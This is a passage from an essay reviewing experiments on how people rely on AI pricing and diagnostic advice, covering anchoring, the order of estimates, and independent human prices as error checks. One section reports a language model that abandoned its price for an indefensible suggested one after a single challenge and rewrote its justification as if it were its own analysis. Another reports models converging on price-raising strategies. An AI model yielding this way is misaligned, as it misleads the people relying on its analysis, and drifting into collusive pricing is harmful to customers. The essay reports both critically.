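Both groups passed the test for a check easily, since they rejected wrong answers far more often than right ones. (The researchers took the majority view of an earlier panel of radiologists as the truth, which makes it easier for other radiologists to be right.) The diagnosis-first group rejected a few more of both. The differences are small enough to be chance, particularly with only 19 people, but suppose they are real. If a fraction *e* of the AI's answers are wrong, diagnosing first prevents mistakes in 4% of those cases and introduces them in 2% of the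 rest. It improves accuracy only if

4e > 2(1 − e)

which means that more than a third of the AI's answers must be wrong. Few companies would keep pricing software that bad. But the mistakes may not be equally costly. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs ten times as much as rejecting a right one, the left-hand side becomes 40e, and recording a judgment first pays off once about 5% of recommendations are wrong.

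After seeing the AI's answers, the diagnosis-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses, and it gave way in about 5% of the cases where it had disagreed with the AI. Even if every change had been an improvement, the group's accuracy would have risen by less than 1 percentage point. Its members were also less likely than the AI-first group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. That's a bad sign for any company that hopes a gap between the two prices will prompt a manager to investigate.

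### Overriding the right items

According to Fogliato and colleagues, earlier experiments with members of the public found mostly small effects from recording a judgment first. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) found that requiring people to record a prediction first slightly improved overall accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who answered first relied less on wrong AI advice. In 2021, Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton had people estimate whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no clear difference between answering before seeing the software's prediction and answering after.

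*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzes the 2021 data and finds a difference after all. Its method separates two ways of using advice badly: following it too often or too rarely, and following it on the wrong items. The method compares three scores:

- R, the best score anyone could get by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's for each item, using all the information available
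- Rᵐ, the best score for someone who follows the AI as often as the person actually did
- B, the person's actual score

The loss from following the AI too often or too rarely is R − Rᵐ, and the loss from following it on the wrong items is Rᵐ − B. The paper divides both losses by the largest possible gain over always following whichever source is better on average.

For example, suppose the manager and the software disagree about 100 flats. The software's price is better for 60 of them and hers for the other 40, and a careful look at each flat would reveal which. R is then 100, and accepting every recommendation would score 60. If she accepts 80 recommendations, she can get at most 80 flats right, so she loses 20 by following the software too often. If she actually gets 64 right, she loses another 16 by following it on the wrong flats.

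Suppose she keeps her own price for exactly 40 flats but picks them at random. She follows the software the right number of times but gets only about 52 flats right, fewer than if she had accepted every software price.

In the reanalysis, people who made their own prediction first lost less from following the algorithm too often or too rarely, but slightly more from following it on the wrong cases. Recording a first judgment therefore seems to have brought their overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them tell good advice from bad. For pricing, this would mean that managers override recommendations at a more sensible rate, but not necessarily in the right cases. The method assumes that people choose either their own answer or the algorithm's, whereas a manager can settle on a price in between, such as $2,050. The paper acknowledges that this assumption fits numerical estimates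 poorly.

If reviewers can't tell which recommendations to follow, the company could use their first answers to choose which recommendations to show. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people first estimate each defendant's risk, and a program then uses their answer to determine whether to show them the algorithm's estimate. McLaughlin and Spiess also favor withholding some recommendations, but in their model that choice doesn't depend on the person's answer. A pricing system that had stored the manager's $1,900 could withhold its own $2,100 if managers had usually been more accurate than the software on similar flats.

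### When the first estimate is two weeks old

The 28 pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues also estimated alone before they saw an AI's figures, but at least two weeks earlier. In the researchers' statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44. AI influenced these experts much more than it influenced the veterinary radiologists, who almost never deferred to it.

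The two tasks are too different to compare directly, because the radiologists decided whether a finding was present or absent, whereas the pathologists could adjust a percentage slightly. The two-week gap may also have mattered. The pathologists had probably forgotten most of their first figures by then, so the 0.55 is unlikely to show that they were defending them. It may instead reflect experts' tendency to see the same thing when they look at the same image again.

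Half the estimates had a ten-second countdown, which raised the weight on the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight on the expert's own figure from 0.57 to 0.50. A manager who has to price many flats quickly might also rely more on the software.

The AI reduced the experts' average error but didn't help them put more images on the right side of the 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert moved their estimate across the threshold to the AI's side. Of those changes, 38 were for the worse and 29 corrected a mistake. The same could happen to a landlord if the software brought most rents slightly closer to the market but also led managers into a few large mistakes.

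Every pathologist worked alone first, so the study can't show whether the order mattered. *First Impressions* varied the order in a study of 278 people, who rated a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The AI summary had more influence when it came first. The reviews had about as much influence after the summary as before it.

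This is mildly encouraging for companies that show the software's price first. If a manager's comparable flats work like the customer reviews, looking at them after seeing the $2,100 can still change her mind. But the participants had to read the reviews, whereas a manager who has already seen a plausible price can skip the comparable flats. Participants also said the reviews were more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more, so they weren't good judges of what had swayed them.

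### Keeping the number from valuers, or warning them about it

The usual way to prevent anchoring in property valuation is never to show the valuer the number that might anchor them. Diaz and Hansz compared valuers who hadn't seen the number with valuers who had, which shows how much seeing it changes a valuation. The comparison doesn't show how recording a price first would affect the final price, because the manager, unlike a blind valuer, sees the software's price before setting the final one.

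Another approach is to show the number and warn people about its influence. Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How (2019), in *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems*, asked 42 South African valuers and 46 students to value an invented office building in Cape Town. The information pack mentioned a pending sale price of 11 million rand, which the researchers had deliberately set low. Some participants used a plain spreadsheet. Others used one with charts, prompts and input checks that ended with an explanation of anchoring and a slider for adjusting their valuation.

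The version with the warning didn't clearly help. The spread of valuations (the standard deviation as a share of the average) was 14.8% with it and 15.6% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 16 of the 41 people who saw the warning changed their valuation, and 9 of those 16 moved it towards the 11 million. The researchers suspect that the message confused people. The average valuation was also slightly closer to 11 million with the warning (13.4 million rand) than without it (13.9 million). Since everyone saw the 11 million, the experiment can't show how much it affected their valuations.

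Evans and colleagues also review earlier attempts to reduce anchoring. George and colleagues found in 2000 that a warning alone wasn't enough. In a 2017 German experiment, Lausberg and Dust got unconvincing results from a simple warning, but valuations varied less when the software took people through each step and made them compare sources. Tidwell and Gallimore reported in 2014 that access to a database of comparable sales seemed to weaken the influence of an earlier expert's opinion.

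Telling people that they may be biased doesn't seem to do much, but giving them better evidence for judging the price themselves might help. The warning that worked in the apartment experiments told people exactly what was odd about the apartment. Recording her own price first gives a manager a reason to look at comparable apartments before she sees the software's recommendation. But if she has little evidence, her first price may be a guess that she then feels obliged to defend.

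### Holding on to a recorded estimate

The best evidence that a recorded estimate can get in the way comes from a master's thesis. Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, asked 183 online workers to estimate the probability that start-up companies would succeed. She randomly assigned them to see an AI's estimate first, to give their own estimate before seeing the AI's, or to work without the AI. Participants believed the AI was 80% accurate, but its estimates were always correct. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

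| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| AI's estimate first | 12.7 |
| Own estimate first | 18.6 |
| No AI | 20.7 |

People who recorded their own estimate first did significantly worse than people who saw the AI's estimate first, and did not do significantly better than people with no AI.

Because the AI was always right, each error is also the distance between a person's estimate and the AI's. Assuming all three groups would have been equally far off without help, seeing the AI's estimate closed about 10% of the gap for people who had answered first and about 38% for people who saw it before answering. In the rent example, a manager who would have charged $1,900 alone would end at about $1,920 after recording a price first and $1,976 after seeing the recommendation first. That $56 difference costs the landlord $56 a month if $2,100 is the right rent, but keeps the rent that much closer to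 the correct figure if $1,900 is right.

An experiment with perfect advice can only show the harm in sticking to a first answer. In the 1995 experiment that introduced the judge-advisor system, the advisors were fellow participants who knew no more than the people they advised, and the people who gave their own answer first were the most accurate. Joaquin suggests that differences in the quality of the advice explain the two experiments' different results. This seems right to me, but it doesn't help a manager whose software is good but sometimes makes bad mistakes.

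Rader and colleagues came closer to that situation in five experiments in 2015. They asked people to guess the ages of strangers in photographs, with advice that was either typical of other people's guesses or unusually high or low. According to Joaquin's summary, people who saw typical advice before guessing ended up further from it than people who guessed first, perhaps because they asked themselves whether the true age was higher or lower and then moved away from the advice. When the advice was extreme, people who saw it first stayed closer to it and were less accurate than people who had already guessed.

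If this carries over to rents, recording a price first matters little when the software recommends roughly what most managers would charge. It matters for large mistakes, such as the $2,900 recommendation based on a bedroom that doesn't exist. A manager who has already recorded $1,900 is more likely to resist that recommendation, and these are the mistakes a landlord most needs her to catch.

A company might be able to keep that benefit and reduce some of the stubbornness by storing the manager's $1,900 without showing it again at the second step. In the apartment and start-up experiments, people saw their first estimate next to the advice, which may have encouraged them to stick to it. The pathologists gave an AI considerably more weight when their own figures were two weeks old, but none of these experiments tested whether hiding a first estimate for a few minutes would have the same effect.

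## Does an independent human price add anything the software lacks?

A price-first step, in which the manager sets a price before seeing the software's, gives the company an independent price of $1,900 alongside the software's $2,100. But the manager and the software can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same data. Suppose both used last year's leases, and a new tram line has since raised rents in the area. Both prices will be too low, and even if they matched, that would be weak evidence that they were right.

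### When the manager and the software make the same mistakes

The earlier formula for the best weight on the software's price assumed that the manager's errors had nothing to do with the software's. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. As before, *h* is the manager's typical error, *s* is the software's, and *w* is the weight on the software's price. The average squared error of the final price is now

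(1 − w)²h² + w²s² + 2w(1 − w)ρhs

The last term is new. It grows with the correlation, because errors in the same direction don't cancel when you average them. The total is smallest when

w = (h² − ρhs) / (h² + s² − 2ρhs)

With typical errors of $200 for the manager and $100 for the software, this gives:

| Correlation | Best weight on the manager's price | Typical error with that weight | Typical error if her price keeps a weight of 0.2 |
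|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | $89 | $89 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | $97 | $98 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | $99 | $103 |
| 0.5 | 0 | $100 | $106 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the manager's price adds nothing. For every dollar the software is too high, she is also a dollar too high on average, and she makes other mistakes as well, so her price is just the software's price with noise added. If she doesn't realize this and keeps giving her own price a weight of 0.2, she does worse than if she accepted every recommendation.

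In general, her price deserves some weight only if the correlation is below s/h. A manager who is as accurate as the software adds something unless their errors are identical. One whose errors are typically four times as large adds something only if the correlation is below 0.25. (Above the limit, the formula gives her price a negative weight, so the best price lies on the far side of the software's. No landlord is likely to try that.)

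### Pricing flats in Vienna

A company can test whether the human price adds anything by checking how well the two prices together predict the true one. The best data on this come from *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,489 people, with an average age of about 25, estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb listings in Vienna from a photo, a description, the review scores and a map. Of these, 500 gave only their own estimates. The other 989 gave a first estimate for each listing, saw an algorithm's price, and then gave a final estimate.

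The algorithm was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used the type of room, the numbers of bedrooms, beds and guests, the district, the number of reviews, the average rating, and whether Airbnb had named the host a "superhost". It didn't use the photo, the description or the exact location, so participants had information it lacked.

People's first estimates seem to have added little to the algorithm's price in the study by Greiner and colleagues. When they predicted the true price from both numbers in the groups with advice, the algorithm's price had a coefficient of about 0.85 and the person's first estimate about 0.05. For the same algorithm price, a first estimate that was $20 higher raised the predicted true price by only about $1.

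The 0.05 is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the first estimates did contain some information that the algorithm's estimates lacked. The test allows for repeated answers from one person, but not for many people pricing the same flat, so it probably overstates the precision. In the rent example, a manager would deserve a similarly small weight if their errors had a correlation of 0.4 with the software's, or if their errors were unrelated to the software's but four times as large. The regression doesn't show whether the participants were making the same mistakes as the algorithm or just guessing badly.

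Some participants earned a fixed sum, while others earned more for accurate estimates or competed in a tournament. Those in the last two groups spent longer on the task, but their first estimates were generally no more accurate than those of participants on fixed pay. The one exception was that paying for accuracy improved the first estimates of people who had read that five local experts had contributed to the algorithm's prices.

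Financial incentives increased reliance on the algorithm among people who received its advice without the mention of experts. Performance pay raised the weight of advice by about 0.09 after the first flat, and the tournament raised it by 0.06 to 0.07. This was sensible, because the algorithm was much better at the task than they were. It gives some support to the view that following the software is mostly sound judgment, since there's no obvious reason why an involuntary pull would get stronger when accuracy is rewarded. But the extra reliance didn't make the final estimates significantly more accurate.

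People who were going to receive advice also spent about six seconds less on each first estimate than people who weren't. They had read a detailed description of the algorithm before they started, so they knew its price was coming. Property managers may likewise put less effort into a first price if they know the software will supply another one. Spending less time did no visible harm in this experiment. The first estimates of people with advice had about twice the coefficient of those from people without it, perhaps because they had learned what flats in Vienna cost from the algorithm's prices for earlier ones.

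The participants were amateurs, and about two thirds of those who received advice were classed as knowing little about Vienna. The "true" price was whatever the host had listed, and the algorithm was trained on hosts' listed prices, so a participant who noticed that a flat was lovely and underpriced would have scored badly. The experiment shows that a stranger's guess adds very little to a decent algorithm's prediction of asking prices, but it can't show how much a manager with five years in the building would add.

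### What a manager may know

A property manager may know that a flat smells of damp, that the kitchen is new, or that the lift has been out of order since March. A hotel manager may know that a trade fair has moved to the following week. This knowledge adds nothing if the software already has the same information. If the software supplier adds a calendar of trade fairs, for example, the hotel manager's knowledge becomes less valuable even though she is no worse at her job.

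Professionals may know a good deal that matters, as Garcia and colleagues found at the nine hotels. That result comes from a fitted model, whereas the Vienna result compares estimates with listed prices, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the value of an independent human price depends heavily on who gives it and whether they have time to use what they know.

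A company can also use a manager's knowledge without asking her to price every flat. Chen, Hu and Li (2022) consider a petrol station manager who isn't convinced by a black-box algorithm's price, and study human knowledge as a guardrail on the algorithm's decisions. A property manager could state once that no one-bedroom flat in her building lets for more than $2,300. If she sets this limit before seeing any recommendations, it is independent of them. It would block the $2,900 recommendation with the invented bedroom, but it wouldn't help to decide between $1,900 and $2,100.

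### The gap between two prices as an alarm

An independent human price can reveal an error in the software's recommendation even if it deserves no weight in the final price. Suppose the software has the wrong floor area for a flat worth $1,900 and recommends $2,400. Managers who price the flat without seeing the recommendation will average about $1,900, or $500 below it, as long as they aren't using the same wrong floor area. Managers who see the recommendation and move 80% of the way toward it will average $2,300, only $100 below it.

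The company may not have lost any information, even though the gap is only $100. If errors are unrelated, an independent price usually differs from the software's by about $224. If every manager always closes exactly 80% of the gap, the usual difference shrinks to about $45. In both cases, the average gap on the flat with the wrong floor area is 2.2 times the usual one. A company that knew managers did this could multiply every gap by five to recover the original gaps, although rounding rents to the nearest $25 would make them less exact.

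So managers ruin the alarm when they accept the recommendation outright or change it without looking at the flat, not when they are steadily pulled towards the displayed price.

Suppose the company investigates every gap above $450. If errors follow a normal distribution, it will investigate about 4% of flats that have no special fault and 59% of flats with a $500 mistake. Now suppose that four managers in five accept whatever recommendation they see and the fifth ignores it. The average gap on the flat with the wrong floor area is again $100, but four times out of five there is no gap. The company then investigates only 12% of the $500 mistakes, and multiplying the gaps by five doesn't help because most of them are zero. A manager who takes $20 off every recommendation to appear to be doing the job does leave a gap, but it's the same whether or not the software has made a mistake.

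Most alarms will be false if large mistakes are rare. If one recommendation in a hundred has a $500 mistake, the company will investigate about 50 flats in every thousand and find 6 of the 10 mistakes. It would catch about 99% of $1,000 mistakes, such as the invented bedroom.

Shared everyday errors can make the alarm more sensitive. At a correlation of 0.5, the manager's price adds nothing to an average, but she and the software tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their usual gap falls from $224 to $173. The company can lower its threshold to about $350 without more false alarms, and it then catches about 81% of the $500 mistakes. For the alarm to work, she only needs to avoid the software's large mistakes. If she took the floor area from the same faulty record, both prices would be $500 too high and the alarm would not go off.

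The company can also find smaller faults by averaging the gaps over many flats. If the software overprices every flat above a bus stop by $100, no single gap will stand out. But over 50 such flats, the independent prices would average about $100 lower than the software's, give or take $32.

### When the software learns from overrides

A manager's price can also affect later recommendations, because much pricing software learns from sales. Sales data show demand only at the price charged. If the software recommends €120 for a room and the manager charges €100, a booking shows that a guest would pay €100, but not whether anyone would have paid €120.

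*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) discusses this problem for bandit algorithms, which try out different prices and move towards the ones that earn the most. In short-term rentals, a bandit usually recommends a multiplier for the price. When a manager overrides the recommendation, the system has to credit the result to either the manager or the algorithm. If the algorithm recommended €120 and the manager's price of €100 led to a booking, crediting the algorithm would teach it that guests accept €120, even though the guest was offered €100.

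Even software that credits sales to the right price can misjudge demand if it has no record of why the manager chose that price. Suppose she charges €150 on festival nights and sells out, then charges €80 during roadworks and sells few rooms. If the software has no record of the festival or the roadworks, the data will show rooms selling better at higher prices, and it may estimate that price hardly affects demand. Her good decisions produced misleading data because the reasons for them were missing. A company could reduce the problem by storing a reason with each price.

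The same paper argues that an advantage of human approval is that it makes prices from before the algorithm arrived valid for its initial training without a statistical correction. Companies usually have years of such prices, and reusing them normally requires the correction because they were set by a different method. This advantage presumably depends on people approving prices in much the same way before and after the algorithm arrived. If managers are now influenced by a number on the screen, the old and new approvals may not be comparable.

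Overrides can also improve the software's learning. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consulting firm's summary of work by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, reports that a manager and an algorithm together can outperform either alone. This requires the manager's judgment to be distinct enough to improve the algorithm's learning, but not so biased that it cancels the algorithm's value. This gives companies another reason to worry about anchoring. If every final rent is within a few dollars of the recommendation, the software learns almost nothing about what would happen at other rents, and it may keep recommending a poor price because nobody has tried a better one.

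CRA also reports that the timing of interventions matters most. Early interventions are valuable because they improve what the algorithm learns, and later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors. An independent price may therefore be more useful in a newly opened building, where the software has few leases to learn from, than in one it has priced for years. In the older building, the manager's main job would be to catch the occasional large mistake.

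### Asking a language model for the second price

A company might ask a language model for the second price to save its managers' time. That price is independent only if the model hasn't been given the first one. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 price recommendations for a premium T-shirt from two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model received a product description, costs, a target profit margin and competitors' prices. Without a suggested price, Claude's median recommendation was $65 and GPT's was $58.

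The researchers then added a sentence saying that someone had suggested a particular price. The source ranged from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey, and the price ranged from $10, below the $12 cost of making the shirt, to $1,000. Both models moved their prices towards the suggestions, but less so as these became harder to justify. Claude generally gave more weight to more credible sources. For ChatGPT, the source mattered most when the suggested price matched its own. Removing some of the financial information, or making it vague, left these effects largely unchanged.

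The models differed more when the suggestion came after they had given a price. The researchers challenged each price by asking whether the model was sure and repeating the suggested price and its source. ChatGPT revised its answers cautiously, but Claude often switched to the suggested price after a single challenge and wrote a new justification that presented it as its own analysis. After repeated challenges, a suggested price of $160 was still rejected in only 19% of the conversations that had remained unresolved, compared with 87% for $10, although both prices were indefensible.

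Recording a price first had a very different effect on Claude than on the veterinary radiologists, who hardly ever changed a recorded diagnosis. A company that uses a language model this way should ask for a price in a fresh conversation, store the answer, and not invite the model to reconsider. The experiment covered one product and two small models well behind the strongest now available, so other models may be less likely to change a recorded price.

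A language model can make the same errors as the software even when it isn't shown the software's price. If it works from the same property record, it also has no information about the bus stop. Asking it a thousand times doesn't help much, because the answers will share most of their errors. In the T-shirt experiment, each model's unprompted prices had a standard deviation of only about $5, yet the two models' averages were about $7 apart.

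Separate models can also agree for reasons unrelated to the right price. When Hillenbrand and colleagues let language models design pricing rules on their own, the advanced reasoning models converged on starting high and then copying the other seller. Prices rose about as much as in the most effective human treatment. If a landlord's software and a language model both tend to recommend high rents in this way, their agreement on $2,100 is weak evidence that the flat would let for that much in a competitive market.

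## What does a price-first step cost in time and consistency?

If managers price every flat before seeing the software's recommendation, a company pays for more of their time. Rents may also depend more on which manager set them.

### How long the extra estimate takes

People can price simple items quickly. In *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024), online participants made about 70 estimates of New York apartment prices from a short table of features. The median participant finished the whole study in 15 minutes and 28 seconds, or about 13 seconds per estimate.

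The Airbnb listings in Vienna took longer, since participants had more to look at. In the regressions by Greiner and colleagues, people on fixed pay spent about 72 seconds on the initial and revised estimates together for the first listing, and about 35 seconds per listing by the second half of the task. These are adjusted figures, not simple averages. The initial estimate took roughly two and a half times as long as the revision, so on later listings people probably spent about 25 seconds on the initial estimate and 10 on the revision. Paying for accuracy added about 24 seconds on the first listing, nearly all of it on the initial estimate, and had no clear effect by the second half.

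A manager who checks a displayed price properly also has to look at the flat, so only part of this time is extra. Suppose she needs 60 seconds to look at a flat and choose a rent, and another 10 to compare her rent with the software's. If she would have spent the 60 seconds anyway, pricing first adds 10 seconds. If she would have clicked "accept" after 5 seconds, it adds 65. The step therefore adds the most time for managers who were checking the least.

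Fogliato and colleagues found, to their surprise, that diagnosing before seeing the AI's answers didn't lengthen the task for veterinary radiologists. This may be because both groups had to examine every X-ray closely, and those who diagnosed first spent little effort on revisions. The study was small, though, and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The order seems to matter more when people are in a hurry. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give sick aliens. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation first were faster than the other groups, but they also over-relied on it more often. Without time pressure, the researchers didn't see this pattern. People would probably have spent some of the saved time catching the AI's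 mistakes.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the time pressure on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under pressure, they behaved much the same way after it ended. If managers react similarly, the habits they form in a busy letting season could last into quieter months.

### Three hundred prices a day

Suppose a landlord's managers review 300 prices a day, and setting their own price before seeing the software's recommendation takes an extra minute each time. That adds five hours of work a day. If the landlord requires this step for only a random 5% of the flats, or 15 a day, it adds 15 minutes.

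Over 20 working days, the sample contains 300 of the 6,000 prices, enough to estimate how often the managers and the software disagree. If they differ by more than $300 on 30 of the sampled flats, the rate across all flats is probably between 7% and 13%.

It takes longer to find out whether the manager's prices or the software's are better, because the landlord sees what happens only at the rent it charges. It could choose between the two prices at random for each of the month's 30 flats, then compare the income from the two groups. But a month provides only about 15 flats per group, so one flat that stands empty for two months could change the result. After a year, each group would have about 180 flats, which is a much better test.

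Checking a sample catches few rare mistakes. If 1% of recommendations contain a $500 error, there will be 60 such errors in a month, and on average only 3 will fall in the sample. The other 57 will get through unless the ordinary review catches them. Even if the managers found no such errors in 300 sampled flats, the true rate could still be about 1%. But the sample can prevent some future errors if it reveals a fault that affects many flats, such as missing data on bus stops.

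The landlord's system has to choose the flats, since managers might pick the easy ones. Managers will still know when a flat is in the sample, because the software's price will be missing. They may then take more care than usual, and the sample would show how well they can price flats but not how well they normally check the software's prices.

### Why independent prices differ

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums for the same cases, each working alone. Their premiums differed far more than the company's executives had expected, so a customer's premium depended partly on which underwriter handled the case.

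Property managers could differ for similar reasons. One may set higher rents than her colleagues on every flat. Another may charge more for a balcony and less for a second bathroom. The same manager may also price the same flat differently on different days. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists' assessments of the same biopsies at two times had a correlation of only 0.61.

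Some of these differences are useful. If one manager has smelled damp in a flat and another has only read its record, their prices should differ. The differences are a problem when two managers with the same information set different rents for the same flat, because at least one of them must be wrong and the tenant's rent depends on which manager happens to set it. A landlord could measure this by sending a few of its sampled flats to two managers.

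### What software advice did to the spread

In *(De)Noise*, 643 people first practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price after each estimate. They then priced 30 others, drawn from the same data as the apartment experiments described earlier. After pricing all 30, they reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. One group looked at each apartment again without any help. Another saw a price from a linear regression, which explained about 86% of the variation in prices and had an average error of $143,200.

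The remaining groups reviewed 15 pairs of apartments side by side and never saw the software's prices. For one of these groups, the pairs were random. For the other two, software picked pairs that the participant had ranked differently from how most people would, and it told one of these groups about the disagreement. Averaged over all 30 apartments, the results were:

| Review | Estimates revised | Average change | Closer to the true price by | Closer to the group average by |
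|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 29% | $65,000 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| With the software's price | 67% | $179,000 | $105,000 | $122,000 |
| Random pairs | 29% | $77,000 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Selected pairs | 39% | $121,000 | $33,000 | $26,000 |
| Selected pairs, with an explanation | 43% | $115,000 | $28,000 | $26,000 |

People gained little from reviewing their estimates without seeing the software's price. They changed more than a quarter of them, but the new estimates were no more consistent than the old. Seeing the software's price made a large difference to both accuracy and consistency, even though everyone had already recorded a price. Both kinds of review were faster than the original pricing for single apartments.

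Much of the gain in consistency can therefore survive a price-first step. We can't tell how much is lost, because no group saw the software's price before making a first estimate, and such a group might have ended up even closer together. In the start-up experiment described earlier, people closed about 10% of the gap to the AI's estimate if they had answered first, and about 38% if they hadn't. If managers' independent rents had a spread of $200, closing 10% of the gap would leave a spread of $180, and closing 38% would leave $124. The participants in *(De)Noise* seem to have been much more willing to revise their estimates, so the loss of consistency could be smaller than that.

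The participants were also amateurs. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that professionals may be more accurate to begin with and have less to gain from the advice.

Comparing pairs of apartments may suit a company that wants more consistent prices without showing managers the software's recommendation. It brought people's rankings into line with the majority's about as well as the software's price did, but it affected their prices much less. Comparing the selected pairs also took longer, and comparing people with the majority won't correct a mistake that most people make.

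### Agreement on the wrong price

People can also become more consistent by copying the same mistake. In the group that saw the software's price, people revised 65% of their estimates towards it, and 47% of those revised estimates matched it exactly, or about three in ten of all estimates. This suggests a good deal of copying, even though the researchers had rounded the advice to the nearest $100,000, which made exact matches more likely because people tend to choose round numbers anyway.

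Suppose that several managers price a $1,900 flat independently. Their prices average $1,900 and have a spread (standard deviation) of $200. They then see the software's price, and each closes 80% of the gap:

| Software's price | Average final price | Spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,900 (correct) | $1,900 | $40 | $40 |
| $2,400 (wrong floor area) | $2,300 | $40 | $402 |

The typical error combines the managers' shared error with the spread between them:

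typical error = √(shared error² + spread²)

The spread falls from $200 to $40 in both cases, so a company that tracked only consistency would see the same improvement. In the second case, however, the managers' typical error doubles. This didn't happen on average in *(De)Noise* because the software was fairly accurate. The estimates still moved toward each other more than they moved toward the true prices, as you'd expect if people picked up some of the software's errors along with its good information.

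Advice doesn't always make people more consistent. If two managers both price a flat at $1,900 and only one accepts a recommendation of $2,100, their prices end up $200 apart. In a pilot on predicting crime, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave people advice that was right only 58% of the time. The advice made their answers more consistent on some cases and less consistent on others, partly because it drew some people away from correct answers. The overall effect wasn't significant.

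A price-first step at least lets the company see this happening, because it can compare the stored first prices with the final ones. If the managers started near $1,900 and all finished near $2,300, someone should look at the flat. In a recommendation-first workflow, the company would have only the final prices, so it would see only that the managers agreed.

### Choosing which prices to collect

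The landlord with 300 prices a day could collect independent prices in several ways. The table assumes that pricing first takes a manager one extra minute, and that a second person, who has to start from scratch, takes three:

| Design | Extra time per day | Flats with an independent price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-first on every flat | 5 hours | 300 | Busy managers may rush the first price |
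| Price-first on a random 5% | 15 minutes | 15 | Doesn't stop errors on the other 285 |
| Price-first on the 10% that are most unusual or valuable | 30 minutes | 30 | Misses errors on flats that look ordinary |
| A second person prices a random 5% without ever seeing the software's prices | 45 minutes | 15 | The second person may know less about the building |

Pricing every flat first may be affordable. At $30 an hour, the five hours it takes each day cost $150. With the alarm described earlier, the landlord would also investigate about 15 large gaps a day. At ten minutes each, these would add $75, for a total of $225 a day. If a $1,900 flat stands empty for a month because its rent was too high, the landlord loses more than eight days of this work would cost. The step therefore pays for itself if, every eight working days, it prevents one such empty month that the ordinary review would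 not have prevented.

The landlord could save more time by collecting an independent price only when a flat comes onto the market. If each flat stays on the list for 30 days, about 10 of the 300 flats priced each day would be new, and pricing them would take 10 minutes. The stored prices would go out of date, but they would still reveal a recommendation based on a bedroom that doesn't exist.

Pricing everything first could be impractical for a hotel. If it sells five types of room up to 300 days ahead, it has 1,500 prices to review. At a minute each, that would take 25 hours of work every day.

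Airbnb hosts have a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, Huang estimates that the difficulty of setting prices costs sellers up to 15% of their profit, and finds that hosts' time is valuable. Huang proposes that the platform decide how prices vary and the host decide their overall level, which removes almost all of the loss in Huang's model. A hotel manager could likewise set a typical price before seeing the software's, and let the software calculate the differences between dates. She would set one price instead of 1,500, but she couldn't use it to spot a mistake in the software's price for a single night.

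A company can also reserve the step for important decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this for material accounting judgments, those large enough to matter to the accounts. The screen hides the AI's output until the accountant records an estimate, the main evidence for it, and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or strengthen the accountant's attachment to a wrong first answer. Writing down the evidence takes longer than typing a rent, but it would help whoever has to settle a disagreement.

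Valuable flats are easy to identify, but unusual ones are harder, because the software's record may contain the error the manager needs to find. For example, a one-bedroom flat recorded as having two bedrooms looks ordinary in the record. The landlord could instead select flats whose recommended rent is far from the last rent, which would catch the $2,900 recommendation for a flat that last let for $1,900. But managers would soon learn that a hidden price usually means a big change, so their first prices would no longer be fully independent. Mixing in the random 5% would make a hidden price a less reliable sign of a big change, and the two groups together would take about 45 minutes a day.

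A second person who never sees the software's prices avoids this problem and can't learn to imitate the software from its past recommendations. She can also work while the manager reviews the same flats in the usual way, so she slows the manager down only if the prices are far apart. But if she works from the software's record without visiting the flat, her price will also include the bedroom that doesn't exist.
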